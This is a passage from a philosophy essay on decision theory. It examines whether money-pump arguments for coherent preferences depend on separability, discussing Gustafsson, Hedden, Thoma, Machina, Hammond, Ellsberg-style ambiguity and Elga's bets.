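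Such findings can still bear on the argument, because both sides rely on intuitions about cases. Arkes and Blumer suggested that people honour sunk costs because they don't want to appear wasteful. Zhu and Feldman's *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* (2025) replicated two of three studies from Arkes's later work on this motive. If most of us think the owner is foolish to take A− only because taking it makes the first trade look like a waste of a dollar, our reaction is weaker evidence that the second trade is irrational.

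Experiments could weaken the opposite intuition in the same way. Perhaps we find forgone options irrelevant because we are thinking of the opera ticket, where ignoring the past gets us something better. Ronayne and colleagues found that people who did well on a test of overriding a tempting first answer were less likely to keep the worse lottery ticket. We should expect this if keeping the worse ticket is a mistake people can notice by thinking again. But the owner who thinks again at the second offer finds no better option that they had overlooked.

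## Rationality at a moment and rationality over time

Some owners may still care about what they gave up for the album. But there is another reason to doubt that the past can make it irrational to take A−. People make trades one at a time, and each time they have only their present beliefs, preferences and options to go on. If rationality concerns only how these fit together at the time, it seems that two people who are alike in these respects should get the same verdict, even if only one of them used to own an egg.

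### Time-slices

The philosopher Brian Hedden defends a thorough version of this idea, called time-slice rationality. A time-slice is a person as they are at a single moment. In *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's book on the subject, Lenman sets out the view's two main claims. The first, Synchronicity, is that all requirements of rationality concern how you are at a time. The second, Impartiality, is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role in deciding how you ought to be now as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

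Hedden (2013), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, considers people who foreseeably damage their own interests through a series of choices. In one example, taken from Derek Parfit, a 20-year-old Russian nobleman is a fervent leftist but knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that commits $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. The two donations would cancel each other out, so at both ages he would rather make neither than both. But at each age he prefers to make the donation he then believes in, whatever happens to the other $50,000, so he makes both.

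One might argue that his preferences must be irrational, as follows:

1. Preferences are irrational if they can put you in a position where, whatever you do, you will have done something that you rationally ought not to do.
2. The nobleman ought to make each donation when the time comes, because he then prefers to make it.
3. He ought not to make both.
4. So whatever he does, he will have done something he ought not to do.

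Hedden rejects step 3. In his view, "ought" applies only to things that you can do and believe to be fully under your control. If hikers doubt that they can cross a swollen creek, it would be odd to call them irrational for looking for another way round, even if they could have crossed. They do control what they decide, and Hedden concludes that a person's options at any time are the decisions they can make then. Two donations forty years apart are not a decision, so it makes no sense to say that the nobleman ought not to make both. He could decide at 20 to make only the first, but if he doesn't expect to stick to that decision, he has no reason to favour it.

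On this view, a foreseeable loss doesn't prove that anyone's preferences are irrational, though they may be irrational on other grounds. Like Kolodny, Hedden suggests that reasons can't support every preference in a cycle. If so, Mr. S. might be irrational for having cyclic preferences, whether or not he loses $25.

A gap in your preferences would be harder to criticise in this way. Suppose one box holds a ticket for a scuba trip and another holds a ticket for a safari. You can't compare the trips, and adding $50 to either one wouldn't make you prefer it. You have to put $50 in one of the boxes, and later you may take either box. If you put the money with the scuba ticket and then take the safari, you could have had the safari and the $50. But neither decision went against your preferences, and on Hedden's view there is nothing else to criticise.

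### A requirement broken at no moment

Gustafsson also thinks that irrationality has to occur at some moment, but he draws the opposite conclusion. In his argument for rational decomposition, he supposes that the owner violates a requirement by making both trades, although neither trade was irrational and nothing was wrong with the owner's preferences or beliefs. Then the owner did nothing irrational at any moment. But people can act only at particular moments, so it is hard to see how such a requirement could guide the owner away from making both trades. It can't do so at the first offer if that trade is acceptable. If it does so at the second, then taking A− is irrational, and the owner violates the requirement at a particular moment after all.

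According to *Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, a requirement is irreducibly diachronic if someone can break it without breaking any requirement that applies at a single moment. Gustafsson and Hedden both reject such requirements. But Gustafsson holds that making both trades is irrational, so he infers that one of the owner's choices must have been irrational. Hedden thinks none of the choices was irrational, so he infers that the series wasn't either. The guidance argument is consistent with both conclusions, so it can't settle this disagreement.

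The argument doesn't support separability either. A rule against taking A− after giving up A would guide the owner at the second offer, and anyone who broke it would break it then. The rule is even compatible with Synchronicity if we word it as "Don't take A− if you remember giving up A", which connects a present choice with a present memory.

Impartiality is a more serious threat to the rule. Suppose a relative traded an egg and $10 for the album and then gave the album away. The recipient would hardly feel obliged to turn down the egg and $9 because of what the relative had given up. If our earlier selves are like other people to us, the owner should feel no more obliged than the recipient. So this defence of separability depends less on the idea that we choose at particular moments than on the much more controversial idea that our own past choices give us no special reasons.

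Hedden compares people like the nobleman to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, whose bad result doesn't show that either was irrational. Gustafsson replies that the prisoners, like the married couple with common property, want different things, whereas Mr. S.'s time-slices want the same things and so should have no trouble coordinating.

The reply seems right about Mr. S. but less convincing about the owner. The owner's slices also agree, but they have no preference between A− and the album. Unless the later slice takes account of what the earlier one gave up, their shared preferences don't determine which it should choose.

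A pattern of choice may also be irrational even though no single choice in it is. Sergio Tenenbaum describes such a case in *Rational Powers in Action III Instrumental Rationality and Indeterminate Ends*. You want to bake a cake, but you are enjoying the radio. Another minute of listening will make no difference to the cake, and the same will be true a minute later. But if you go on like this all afternoon, there will be no cake. Tenenbaum argues that the idea of an ideal moment to stop is an illusion. Stopping at some points would clearly leave enough time for an acceptable cake, but a theory of rationality can't specify exactly when you should get up.

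Gustafsson answers a similar puzzle, about a person who accepts tiny increases in pain for money. He says that such cases depend on cyclic preferences, which his money pump shows to be irrational. If so, the person's preferences are irrational at every moment, and the case is not a counterexample to decomposition. His argument against cycles isn't circular, since it doesn't assume decomposition, but it does assume separability, so people who doubt separability need not accept his answer. Some listeners may also have no cyclic preferences, only an aim, such as a decent cake and a decent amount of radio, that is too vague to determine the minute at which to stop.

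A sensible listener would choose a time more or less at random, say three o'clock, and get up then. But at three o'clock, getting up a minute later would be just as good, and it isn't obvious why the earlier decision should matter.

### One chooser over time

One answer is that the person who chose three o'clock and the person who has to get up are a single agent carrying out a single plan. Edward McClennen based his theory of resolute choice on this idea.

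Jaffray interprets resolute choice as cooperation between a person's successive selves. Backward induction results when they don't cooperate. But these selves are well placed to cooperate, because they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. It could be enough for each self to avoid any step that belongs only to "dominated" strategies, those that turn out worse than some other available strategy whatever happens, so the first self doesn't have to dictate to the rest. Jaffray shows that this minimal agreement protects the agent from money pumps, though in some problems with chance events the agent can still follow a dominated strategy. If the owner's selves made such an agreement, it would exclude only the choice of A−.

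David Gauthier argued that following through on a plan can be the best way to serve your own aims. Suppose a neighbour will help with your harvest this week only if she believes you will help with hers next week, and she is good at telling whether you will. You sincerely agree, and she helps. When her turn comes, you would rather stay at home. Gauthier thought you should go, because carrying out this plan leaves you better off than if you had never made it. He relied on that comparison rather than on what you could gain by breaking your word now.

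Michael Bratman also gives plans a central place in rational life, but he doesn't go as far as Gauthier. We need plans because we have limited time to deliberate and have to coordinate with other people and with ourselves at later times, and plans would be of little use for this if we reopened them at every opportunity. They also settle questions that our preferences leave open, which is the sort of help the owner needs. But Bratman thinks a rational agent looks at what they can still affect. If your neighbour's help is already in the past, and you are sure you would do better by staying at home and would never regret it, then having planned to go doesn't make it rational to go. His account gives the owner a good reason to be someone who doesn't keep reopening decisions. As with Nozick's gym-goer, it is a further question whether each departure from a useful habit is irrational.

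A more direct proposal is that deciding to do something gives you a reason to do it. The usual objection, which philosophers call bootstrapping, is that you could then justify any foolish act just by deciding on it. Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, accepts this objection and argues that an intention instead creates a strict requirement. You must carry the intention out unless you repudiate it, but you may repudiate it without any reason.

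Broome applies this to incommensurable values. When reasons don't settle which of two goods to pursue, you have to pick one. The intention you form then keeps you from switching back and forth, even though you have learned nothing that makes your choice look better than before.

Broome's requirement fits the owner's situation well. Someone who has chosen the album and still intends to keep it shouldn't absent-mindedly swap it for A−. But an owner who simply changes their mind at the second offer meets the requirement and still loses the dollar. The second trade would be irrational only under a stricter requirement that forbids dropping an intention without a reason. An arbitrary decision in favour of the album would then bind the owner almost as firmly as a reason would, which is uncomfortably close to bootstrapping.

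### Five ways of being resolute

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice looks plausible only until someone explains how it is supposed to work. Apart from the conservative approach, which never overrules a preference, he finds five versions in the literature. To compare them, suppose Mr. S. enters the Upfront Money Pump with a plan to refuse every offer and keep A. The third offer is the hard one to refuse, because he prefers C to A.

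On the counter-preferential approach, Mr. S. refuses C even though he still prefers it to A, all things considered. Gustafsson finds this irrational because Mr. S.'s preferences are supposed to reflect everything he cares about. Gauthier could reply that Mr. S. is better off for following the plan, since without it he would have paid $25 at the start. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that Mr. S. is now choosing between A and C. That answer is persuasive as long as the aim of each choice is to get what one prefers among the options still available.

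On the revision approach, adopting the plan changes Mr. S.'s preferences, so that he no longer wants C when the head offers it. According to Rabinowicz, this is how McClennen explained why the agent sticks to the plan. Gustafsson treats this change in preferences, like any other change of mind, as a concession that the cycle was at fault. He also objects that changing one's preferences would be an option that the original decision tree did not contain. If we add it, we can also give it a cost high enough that Mr. S. won't take it.

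Rabinowicz has a good reply to the complaint about extra options. A resolute agent "is not a robot" but makes a new decision at each step of the plan and can depart from it each time. So we can describe such an agent without adding a move to the tree. But this doesn't answer the complaint that Mr. S. has to give up the preferences he wanted to defend. The owner is in a better position, since they could keep the album without revising anything.

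The constraint approach is more drastic, because once Mr. S. has adopted the plan, he can't depart from it. This is unlike planning, since people who have made plans usually know that they could still break them. Gustafsson adds that a way of tying oneself down, like Ulysses' ropes, would again be an extra option that could have a price.

A defender can appeal to prediction instead of the inability. Rabinowicz's "wise" chooser counts a plan as feasible if they expect to carry it out once they adopt it, then picks the best feasible plan. More resolute people therefore have more plans to choose from. If Mr. S. knows that he sticks to his decisions, he can keep A. But Rabinowicz regards this self-control as desirable, not rationally required. It varies from person to person and tends to weaken over longer periods. A person who lacks it can still make the best decision open to them at each moment.

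On the second-order approach, Mr. S. prefers C to A but has a stronger preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that anything with this much influence on his choice should already count in his overall preference between the two options. One could answer that the preference for steadfastness is about which of his desires should govern him, not which option is better. But if it determines his choice, either he prefers overall to keep A or he is choosing against his overall preference. So this approach seems to reduce to one of the others.

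The fine-grained approach counts the plan as part of the outcomes. Mr. S. now compares A as planned with C in breach of the plan. Gustafsson sees no reason to care about the plan for its own sake, especially since Mr. S. preferred C to A even when he made the plan. The best reply is that some people do care about sticking to their own decisions, much as Sally cares about her work on rococo architecture, and it is hard to prove that they shouldn't. But this reply defends only people who have that concern, and a money pump can just as well involve someone who doesn't.

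### Thoma's two standards

Most of these objections assume that your preferences among the options still open should decide what you do. Johanna Thoma questions this assumption in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Thoma asks which of a person's attitudes determine their ends.

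Her example is Frieda, whose preferences violate independence in a way that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Frieda would rather have $1 million for certain than an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But she would rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million.

Suppose she faces the second of these choices in stages. Someone draws one of a hundred tickets, numbered 1 to 100. If the number is between 1 and 89, she gets nothing. If it is higher, she learns only that it is above 89, and then chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million unless the ticket is number 100. She knows she will then prefer the certain million. But before the draw, she prefers the gamble and is willing to pay a small fee to commit to it.

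| What Frieda does | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the certain million after the draw | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gambles after the draw | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Pays before the draw to commit to the gamble | Loses the fee | $5 million less the fee | Loses the fee |

If Frieda uses backward induction, she pays the fee to commit herself. Whichever ticket comes up, she is then worse off by that fee than if she had gambled without committing.

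Hammond's argument for expected utility requires Frieda to use backward induction and to end up with what she would have chosen in a single choice at the start. She can't meet both conditions, and Thoma argues that each depends on a different standard of instrumental rationality.

- Open prospects: at each moment, your ends depend on your preferences among the prospects you can still bring about. This supports backward induction.
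- Initial prospects: your ends depend on your preferences among all the prospects that were open at the start, even after some have gone. This supports Hammond's condition.

Frieda should take the certain million after the draw if she is judged by her open prospects, even though she wouldn't have chosen this beforehand. If she is judged by her initial prospects, she should gamble, and backward induction is the mistake. She can meet either standard without changing her preferences. If both sets of preferences count among her ends, Thoma thinks she should look for a compromise between them. She isn't required to acquire new preferences to remove the conflict.

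For Thoma, the general ban on sure losses depends on the view that only attitudes to outcomes determine a person's ends, and that gambles are merely means. If attitudes to gambles could also be ends in themselves, a person might love certainty so much that they would take a worse result for sure over a gamble that is better however it turns out. We couldn't then call it irrational in general to choose something that is certain to be worse. Thoma doesn't base the ban on initial prospects, even though Frieda's loss is relative to something she could have had at the start.

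By that standard, Frieda is wrong to pay the fee, but she also has more freedom after the draw. Suppose the Cookie Monster cares only about how many cookies it eats. It could give up 40 cookies for an even chance of 100, or it could refuse, and neither choice is clearly better for it. This would not hold if it had to give up 99. If agents may adopt any reasonable attitude to risk, Frieda may gamble after the draw although she prefers the certain million. She could then keep her preferences without needing to pay the fee.

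The argument that Frieda's preferences are irrational requires that she does something irrational and that she could avoid it only by having different preferences. Thoma concludes that no single standard supports both claims, so the argument seems to work only because it switches between standards.

Gustafsson replies that we can accept both open prospects and initial prospects. If Frieda's preferences force her to violate one of them, she is irrational, which is what the argument was meant to prove. The two standards are consistent, since people whose preferences conform to expected utility theory can always satisfy both.

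This reply works only if both standards apply to Frieda's choice. Thoma presents them as rival accounts of what Frieda's ends are, and there is nothing wrong with failing to meet a standard that doesn't apply to you. Everyone who drives violates either the British rule about which side of the road to use or the French one, and people who never drive violate neither, but this doesn't show that it is wrong to drive. Gustafsson would need a separate argument that both standards apply to Frieda at once.

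Accepting both standards would also weaken his case against gaps. At the second offer, the owner has no preference between the album and A−, so the open prospects standard doesn't settle the choice, but the initial prospects standard does. Among the options open at the start, the owner preferred A to A− and didn't prefer any option to the album, so keeping the album serves those preferences and taking A− doesn't. Someone who never had the egg could take A− without failing by either standard. If both standards are genuine, separability is false, and we can say the owner's mistake was the second trade.

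Gustafsson can avoid this by relying only on his Principle of Unexploitability, which is weaker than Hammond's condition. But he then needs another explanation of why A's past availability matters to the owner at the second offer, or to anyone judging the owner. If the explanation is that the owner ends up with a worse outcome than they could have had, they can prevent that by keeping the album, and unlike Frieda, they don't have to choose against a preference to do so.

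Thoma's diagnosis is much less helpful in the case of Mr. S. His options are jobs with fixed salaries, so he can't defend refusing C as one of several reasonable attitudes to risk. If his preferences between outcomes determine his ends, his preference for C over A helps determine them, and Thoma herself thinks it seems irrational to choose against a preference of this kind. So his payment violates the same standard that leads him to make it. But an instrumental standard takes people's ends as given. We can use it to show that Mr. S. can't serve all of his ends together, but not that he shouldn't have them. That would take a different kind of requirement, such as a ban on conflicting attitudes.

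### Policies chosen before the facts are in

Frieda wouldn't need to pay to commit herself if she carried out the policy she preferred before the draw. Some decision theorists think a rational agent behaves this way. They call an agent "updateless" if it follows the policy it would have judged best before it received its information, even if it could do better in the present situation by abandoning that policy. *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects separability on these grounds, arguing that an agent must give it up to succeed in some decision problems. The essay suggests that when you choose, you are also choosing for your counterparts in situations that did not come about.

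The standard example is Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging. A very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You know all this in advance. Before the toss, the expected gain from a policy of paying is

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

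and the expected gain from a policy of refusing is zero. The coin then lands tails. Nothing you do now will get you the $10,000, so if you judge the choice as though the decision tree began here, you will keep your $100. An updateless agent pays, and agents who pay do better on average over many such tosses.

Many people find it absurd to hand over money because of something that did not happen. They can agree that it is good to be disposed to pay, at least before the toss, and still deny that it is rational to pay once the coin has landed. Defenders of updatelessness find it odd that a theory of rational choice should lead people to hope they won't follow it. But these defenders have to say how far back an agent should go. If you go back to before you knew that this predictor existed, you have to take account of other predictors you might have met, who would have rewarded you for refusing.

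A money pump has no such predictor, but the agent's own foresight has a similar role. Mr. S. pays $25 because he predicts that he would otherwise accept B. If he could predict that he would refuse both B and C, he could keep A for free. So what he gets depends on how he would respond to offers he never reaches, just as your $10,000 depends on what you would do if the coin landed tails.

Even so, an updateless Mr. S. may not know what to do, because he has to decide which policy is best and his preferences are cyclic. Rabinowicz calls a cycle "benign" if the person still considers some option worth choosing when all of them are available, and "vicious" if not. If the cycle is vicious, a resolute agent has no plan to commit to, and an updateless agent would likewise have no policy to follow.

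Frieda's policy is to gamble after the draw. The owner's can be to keep the egg or to swap it for the album and keep that, but no acceptable policy ends with A−. To follow her policy, Frieda has to turn down a certain million that she prefers by then, and the person who meets Nesov's predictor has to give up $100 for nothing. The owner only has to keep an album they like no less than the dealer's offer. Someone who would never pay the predictor could still accept a more modest principle, that a policy chosen at the start should settle what present preferences leave open. Separability permits the owner to stick to such a policy, but under the more modest principle it would be a mistake not to.

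## Which arguments for coherence need the premise

The money pumps against Mr. S. and the owner of the egg both assume separability. Other arguments for coherence concern risk, unknown odds, and single choices with no history. Some of these assume separability directly, others rely on a conclusion derived from it, and a few don't need it.

### A lottery before the choice

Suppose Nina would rather have $3,000 for sure than an 80% chance of $4,000. She would also rather have a 20% chance of $4,000 than a 25% chance of $3,000. Most people chose as Nina does when the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked them these two questions in a 1979 study, with the prizes in Israeli pounds. The second pair is the first pair with every chance divided by four, so her preferences violate independence.

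Now a lottery comes before the first choice. Nina draws one of four cards, three of which win nothing. If she draws the fourth, she chooses between $3,000 for sure and the 80% chance of $4,000.

| Nina's plan | Blank card (75%) | Lucky card, gamble would win (20%) | Lucky card, gamble would lose (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure money | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Gamble | $0 | $4,000 | $0 |

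Before the draw, the plan to take the sure money gives her a 25% chance of $3,000 and the plan to gamble gives her a 20% chance of $4,000, so she prefers the plan to gamble. Once she has the lucky card, she prefers to take $3,000 for sure. She can't both carry out her plan and choose as she would if there had never been any blank cards.

Three assumptions produce this conflict:

1. Nina judges a plan only by the overall chances it gives her of each prize.
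2. After the draw, she chooses as if the decision tree began there.
3. She carries out the plan she preferred before the draw.

Anyone who meets all three assumptions has to satisfy independence. If you prefer X to Y, the second assumption implies that you would choose X after the draw. The third then implies that you already preferred the plan of choosing X, and the first implies that you therefore prefer a gamble on X to the same gamble with Y in its place.

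The second assumption is separability, applied to possibilities that didn't come about. The first is more questionable than it looks. Kahneman and Tversky also asked people to choose before a two-stage game like Nina's began, and 78% picked the sure money. They seem to have ignored the first stage, even though the overall chances were the same as in the second original question.

Gustafsson turns the conflict into a money pump. Suppose Nina already has a ticket that gives her the 80% gamble if she draws the lucky card. A dealer offers to leave her alone if she pays him $10. If she refuses and draws the lucky card, he will offer to buy the gamble from her for $3,000. She predicts that she would accept, so refusing now would in effect give her a 25% chance of $3,000. She prefers her ticket, even with $10 less, so she pays. But she could have kept the ticket for free by refusing both offers.

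Frieda paid her fee for the same reason. The pump relies on separability when Nina predicts that she would take the $3,000, but it doesn't require her preferences to be complete or transitive.

### Hammond's theorem and Machina's objection

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived the whole of expected utility theory from conditions on how an agent behaves in decision trees. There are two main conditions:

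- Consistency: the agent behaves in any part of a tree as it would if that part were the whole tree.
- Consequentialism: which results the agent may end up with depends only on which results are available, and not on the structure of the tree.

From these, Hammond proves that the agent's choices must follow a single complete ranking, and that this ranking satisfies independence and a similar principle for events with unknown probabilities. If the agent's behaviour is also continuous, the agent maximizes expected utility.

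"Consistency" sounds like a requirement to carry out one's plans. But Huntley and Troffaes point out that it corresponds exactly to their own condition of subtree perfectness, which makes everything outside the remaining part of the tree irrelevant. So the disputed premise is one of Hammond's two conditions, under a name that few people would object to. (They also note that Hammond's informal description of consequentialism is stronger than the definition he uses in his proofs.)

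Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, accepts the proof but rejects the premise. People like Nina don't evaluate each branch of a tree separately before the draw, so it would be odd to require them to start afterwards. Machina treats a risk Nina has already run like a meal she has already eaten. It is over, but it can still affect what she wants next. She should therefore keep comparing whole plans, including the blank cards, and take the gamble. Her later choice then matches her plan, and the dealer can't get his $10.

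This is a coherent way to choose, which is enough to show that Hammond's theorem can't persuade anyone who doubts separability. But Nina has a weaker case than Machina's mother, who can explain why she won't toss the coin again. Nina presumably liked the $3,000 because it was certain, and now that she has the lucky card, it is certain. The only reason she can give for turning it down is that she could have drawn a blank card. A past meal can matter to a later choice because it leaves a person full, but it isn't clear how the blank cards Nina didn't draw change her situation.

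### When the odds are unknown

The same conflict arises when people don't know the probabilities. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) gives a version of Daniel Ellsberg's example in which an urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other eighty are red or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather win $10 if a ball drawn from the urn is black than if it is red, but they would also rather win if it is red or yellow than if it is black or yellow.

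No probabilities fit both preferences, because the first implies that black is more likely than red and the second implies the reverse. Economists call these people ambiguity-averse. In one popular model, they judge each bet by its average payoff under the worst possible mix of balls. A bet on black is then worth $3.33 and a bet on red is worth nothing, while "red or yellow" is worth $6.67 and "black or yellow" is worth $3.33.

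Suppose such a person will win $10 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, she will be told and can bet on black or red. Beforehand, she plans to bet on red, because she will then win if the ball is red or yellow. But once she knows the ball isn't yellow, the chance of black is at least a third and the chance of red could be zero, so she prefers to bet on black.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain’t bad*, describes what follows as a choice of two things out of three. A theorist can allow every attitude to ambiguity, require people to ignore what is no longer possible, or require them to carry out their plans, but cannot do all three without restriction. Economists have tried each way out:

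- Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff give up separability. Their agent bets on red as planned, because she revises her beliefs in a way that depends on the plan.
- Siniscalchi gives up the requirement to carry out plans. This agent predicts that she will bet on black, and takes that into account when she makes earlier choices.
- Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restrict the attitudes to ambiguity that an agent can have, so that the conflict doesn't arise.

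Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the available responses are bad enough to discredit Ellsberg's preferences. They object to the first by describing a person who can pay a fee to add the $10 prize for yellow. She then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on black or red. Paying the fee doesn't change what she learns or what the later bets pay.

Suppose the fee is $3. Paying it and planning to bet on red is worth $6.67 − $3 = $3.67, while keeping the money and betting on black is worth $3.33. So she pays, and if the ball isn't yellow, she bets on red. If the fee were $4, she would keep her money and bet on black. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that her later bet depends on an irrelevant sunk cost, which most economists would consider absurd.

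The comparison with sunk costs seems misleading. She would make the same bet if she had paid nothing for the chance to win on yellow. The fee affects her bet only because it bought her that chance. So the example is an objection to counting chances that didn't come about, as opponents of separability want to do. Calling such a chance a sunk cost adds no reason against counting it.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein count a choice as rational if people would stand by it after someone had explained its consequences to them. Siniscalchi accepts this test, but replies that some people would stand by their choices, and that Al-Najjar and Weinstein expect embarrassment because of their own tastes.

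The reply also applies to their complaint that Siniscalchi's kind of agent avoids information. Suppose the person will win on yellow anyway, and can bet on black or red, either now or after learning whether the ball is yellow. If she chooses now, she bets on red, which is worth $6.67. If she waits, she expects to bet on black, which by her present standards is worth only $3.33 in all. So she prefers not to know. Siniscalchi argues that she doesn't dislike information itself, because she wouldn't mind learning this if she could commit herself to red. Ulysses, similarly, has no objection to hearing the song as long as he is tied to the mast.

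Siniscalchi also has misgivings about giving up separability, because people could then react differently to the same information depending on what else might have happened. But he treats this as a drawback for theorists to weigh, not as proof that such people are irrational.

Gustafsson does think he has a proof, and adapting it to this urn shows what the forgone chance might be worth. A coin toss will decide which bet a person holds. On heads she wins $10 if the ball is black or yellow, and on tails she wins $10 if it is red. Whatever the mix of balls, this gives her exactly an even chance of winning. After the toss, a dealer will offer to exchange her bet for another if she pays him 20 cents. On heads he offers a bet on red or yellow, and on tails a bet on black. She prefers each swap. But if she would swap either way, she still has an even chance of winning, with 20 cents less. Since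 she can foresee this, she pays the dealer 10 cents before the toss to go away.

Here the unrealized chance served as a hedge. Before the toss, a mix of balls that is bad for one of her two possible bets is good for the other. After the toss, she has lost that protection, and she pays to get out of the bet she is left with. Separability implies that she should ignore the lost hedge, while on Machina's view she should judge her bet as half of a pair that was safe when she accepted it. I find Machina's view easier to understand here than in Nina's case, though it still implies that she should keep a bet she would gladly swap if she had just been given it.

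### What depends on what in Gustafsson's case

Gustafsson argues for the axioms of expected utility theory one at a time, and later arguments use the conclusions of earlier ones. Only the arguments against cycles and gaps, which use the Upfront Money Pump and the Precaution Money Pump, do not depend on the others.

The argument for transitivity begins by setting aside cyclic preferences and preferences with gaps as already shown to be irrational. That leaves preferences like those of a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. The drinker is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two lumps and three, but prefers three to one. One of Gustafsson's methods is to turn these preferences into a cycle by offering gambles on three possible events:

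| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Second gamble | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Third gamble | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

The drinker prefers the result of the first gamble to that of the second if event 1 happens, and is indifferent between them otherwise. So the drinker should prefer the first gamble to the second. In the same way, the drinker should prefer the second to the third and the third to the first. These preferences form a cycle, and the Upfront Money Pump applies.

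In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) objects that this method doesn't always work, because what people want can depend on the event. He imagines a climber who doesn't know how fit they will be next year. If they are very fit, three mountains will seem equally dull, and if they are unfit, equally horrible. They will prefer the highest to the lowest only if they are moderately fit, and even then they won't be able to tell either from the one in between. Gambles on the climber's fitness then produce only one strict preference, which is not enough for a cycle. Mongin adds that a roulette wheel wouldn't help, since each colour would still leave the climber's fitness uncertain. He concludes that the argument is valid but limited in scope.

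An agent can violate the version of independence that expected utility theory needs in three ways. If she prefers X to Y, she could prefer the gamble on Y to the gamble on X, as Nina does, be indifferent between the gambles, or have a gap between them. The pump that takes Nina's $10 works directly only on the first kind of agent. Gustafsson excludes the gap by appealing to completeness. To deal with indifference, he makes X slightly worse and uses transitivity. The agent still prefers the worsened X to Y, but she now prefers the gamble on Y to the gamble on the worsened X, as Nina does.

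The argument for continuity depends on all three of the other axioms. Its remaining step concerns people like the one who won't risk sudden death for a second candy bar. Suppose this person has a gamble that will almost certainly give them two candy bars and otherwise kill them. They would pay a fixed price to remove the risk, however close to zero it was. Gustafsson calls this "almost" a money pump, because the exploiter gives up something, though it is worth next to nothing. The person makes a single trade and has refused nothing beforehand, so this step doesn't use separability. The argument for continuity relies on separability only through the arguments for the other axioms.

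So anyone who rejects separability completely can reject the whole series of arguments. The more modest view, that the past may settle only what present preferences leave open, doesn't help Mr. S. or Nina, who would have to act against a preference to keep their money. But it blocks the argument for completeness, and with it the arguments for transitivity, for the stronger version of independence and for continuity.

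The preferences of an agent with gaps who takes this view are still constrained, because Gustafsson's argument for Suzumura consistency, which Bradley's rule requires, doesn't depend on completeness. So someone could accept all of Gustafsson's money-pump arguments except the one against gaps and still choose by Strong Maximality.

### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga gave a similar argument about beliefs in 2010. Many philosophers think that if your evidence about some claim is thin, you needn't give it an exact probability. You might only be able to say that its probability is somewhere between 10% and 80%. Elga argues that you do need an exact probability, because otherwise you could refuse both of two bets that someone offers you in turn:

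| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Second bet | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

If you give the claim an exact probability p and care only about money, the first bet is worth 15 − 25p dollars to you, and the second is worth 25p − 10. The first is worth taking if p is below 0.6, and the second if p is above 0.4, so you will always want at least one of them. But if your probability is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8 instead of an exact number, the first bet could be worth anything from −$5 to $12.50, and the second anything from −$7.50 to $10. On many accounts, you may then refuse either bet. If you refuse both, you miss the $5 that taking both would have guaranteed, even though you knew both offers were coming.

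You are then in much the same position as the owner of the egg, except that the gap comes from your beliefs, not your tastes. The obvious reply is again that you may refuse either bet but mustn't refuse the second after refusing the first. Elga responds by appealing to a form of separability. If you care only about money, you face the same choice about the second bet whether or not someone offered you another bet earlier, so the same answer should be permissible.

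Defenders of inexact probabilities have mostly resisted this step. Weatherson's rule, from which Thornley took the name Caprice, lets you act on any probability in your range but requires all your choices to fit a single one. For example, you could refuse the first bet by acting on 0.7, but you would then have to take the second, because no single probability fits both refusals. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argued in 2014 that people with inexact probabilities can make reasonable series of decisions, and that Elga's assumptions are too strong. Sarah Moss suggested that it matters whether you changed your mind between the two offers.

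These replies never require you to take a bet that you would prefer to refuse, but they still have to explain why the first refusal matters, as Thornley did. The person who faces Elga's bets has also done less wrong than the owner who loses a dollar, because they have only failed to collect money and haven't lost any.

Gustafsson has a reason for not counting missing a sure gain as irrational in general. Suppose someone offers you more and more money without end. You can stop at any point and keep what you have, but if you never stop, you must give it all back and pay a little extra. Whenever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later, so even a person with coherent preferences has to miss a sure gain. His principle therefore forbids only paying for what you could have kept for free. Elga needs a stronger principle, perhaps limited to short series of offers. Such a principle seems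 plausible enough for two bets, but it is an extra assumption.

### Arguments with no earlier choice

Representation theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, show that preferences that obey certain axioms fit a utility function. They involve no series of choices, and they don't need separability because they assume the axioms. They therefore give someone who rejects an axiom, such as completeness or independence, no reason to accept it.

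Independence is also closely related to separability. Independence lets you compare two gambles while ignoring any part they share. When the shared part is a chance that fails to come about, separability tells you to ignore it afterwards. Siniscalchi notes that, for events whose probabilities we don't know, a counterpart of independence called the Sure-Thing Principle is equivalent to separability and dynamic consistency together, given the usual rule for revising preferences. So a theorist who starts from the axioms still faces the question of forgone chances, in a different form.

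Gustafsson's 2013 argument against cycles doesn't need a series of choices either, because it has Mr. S. choose among all three jobs at once.

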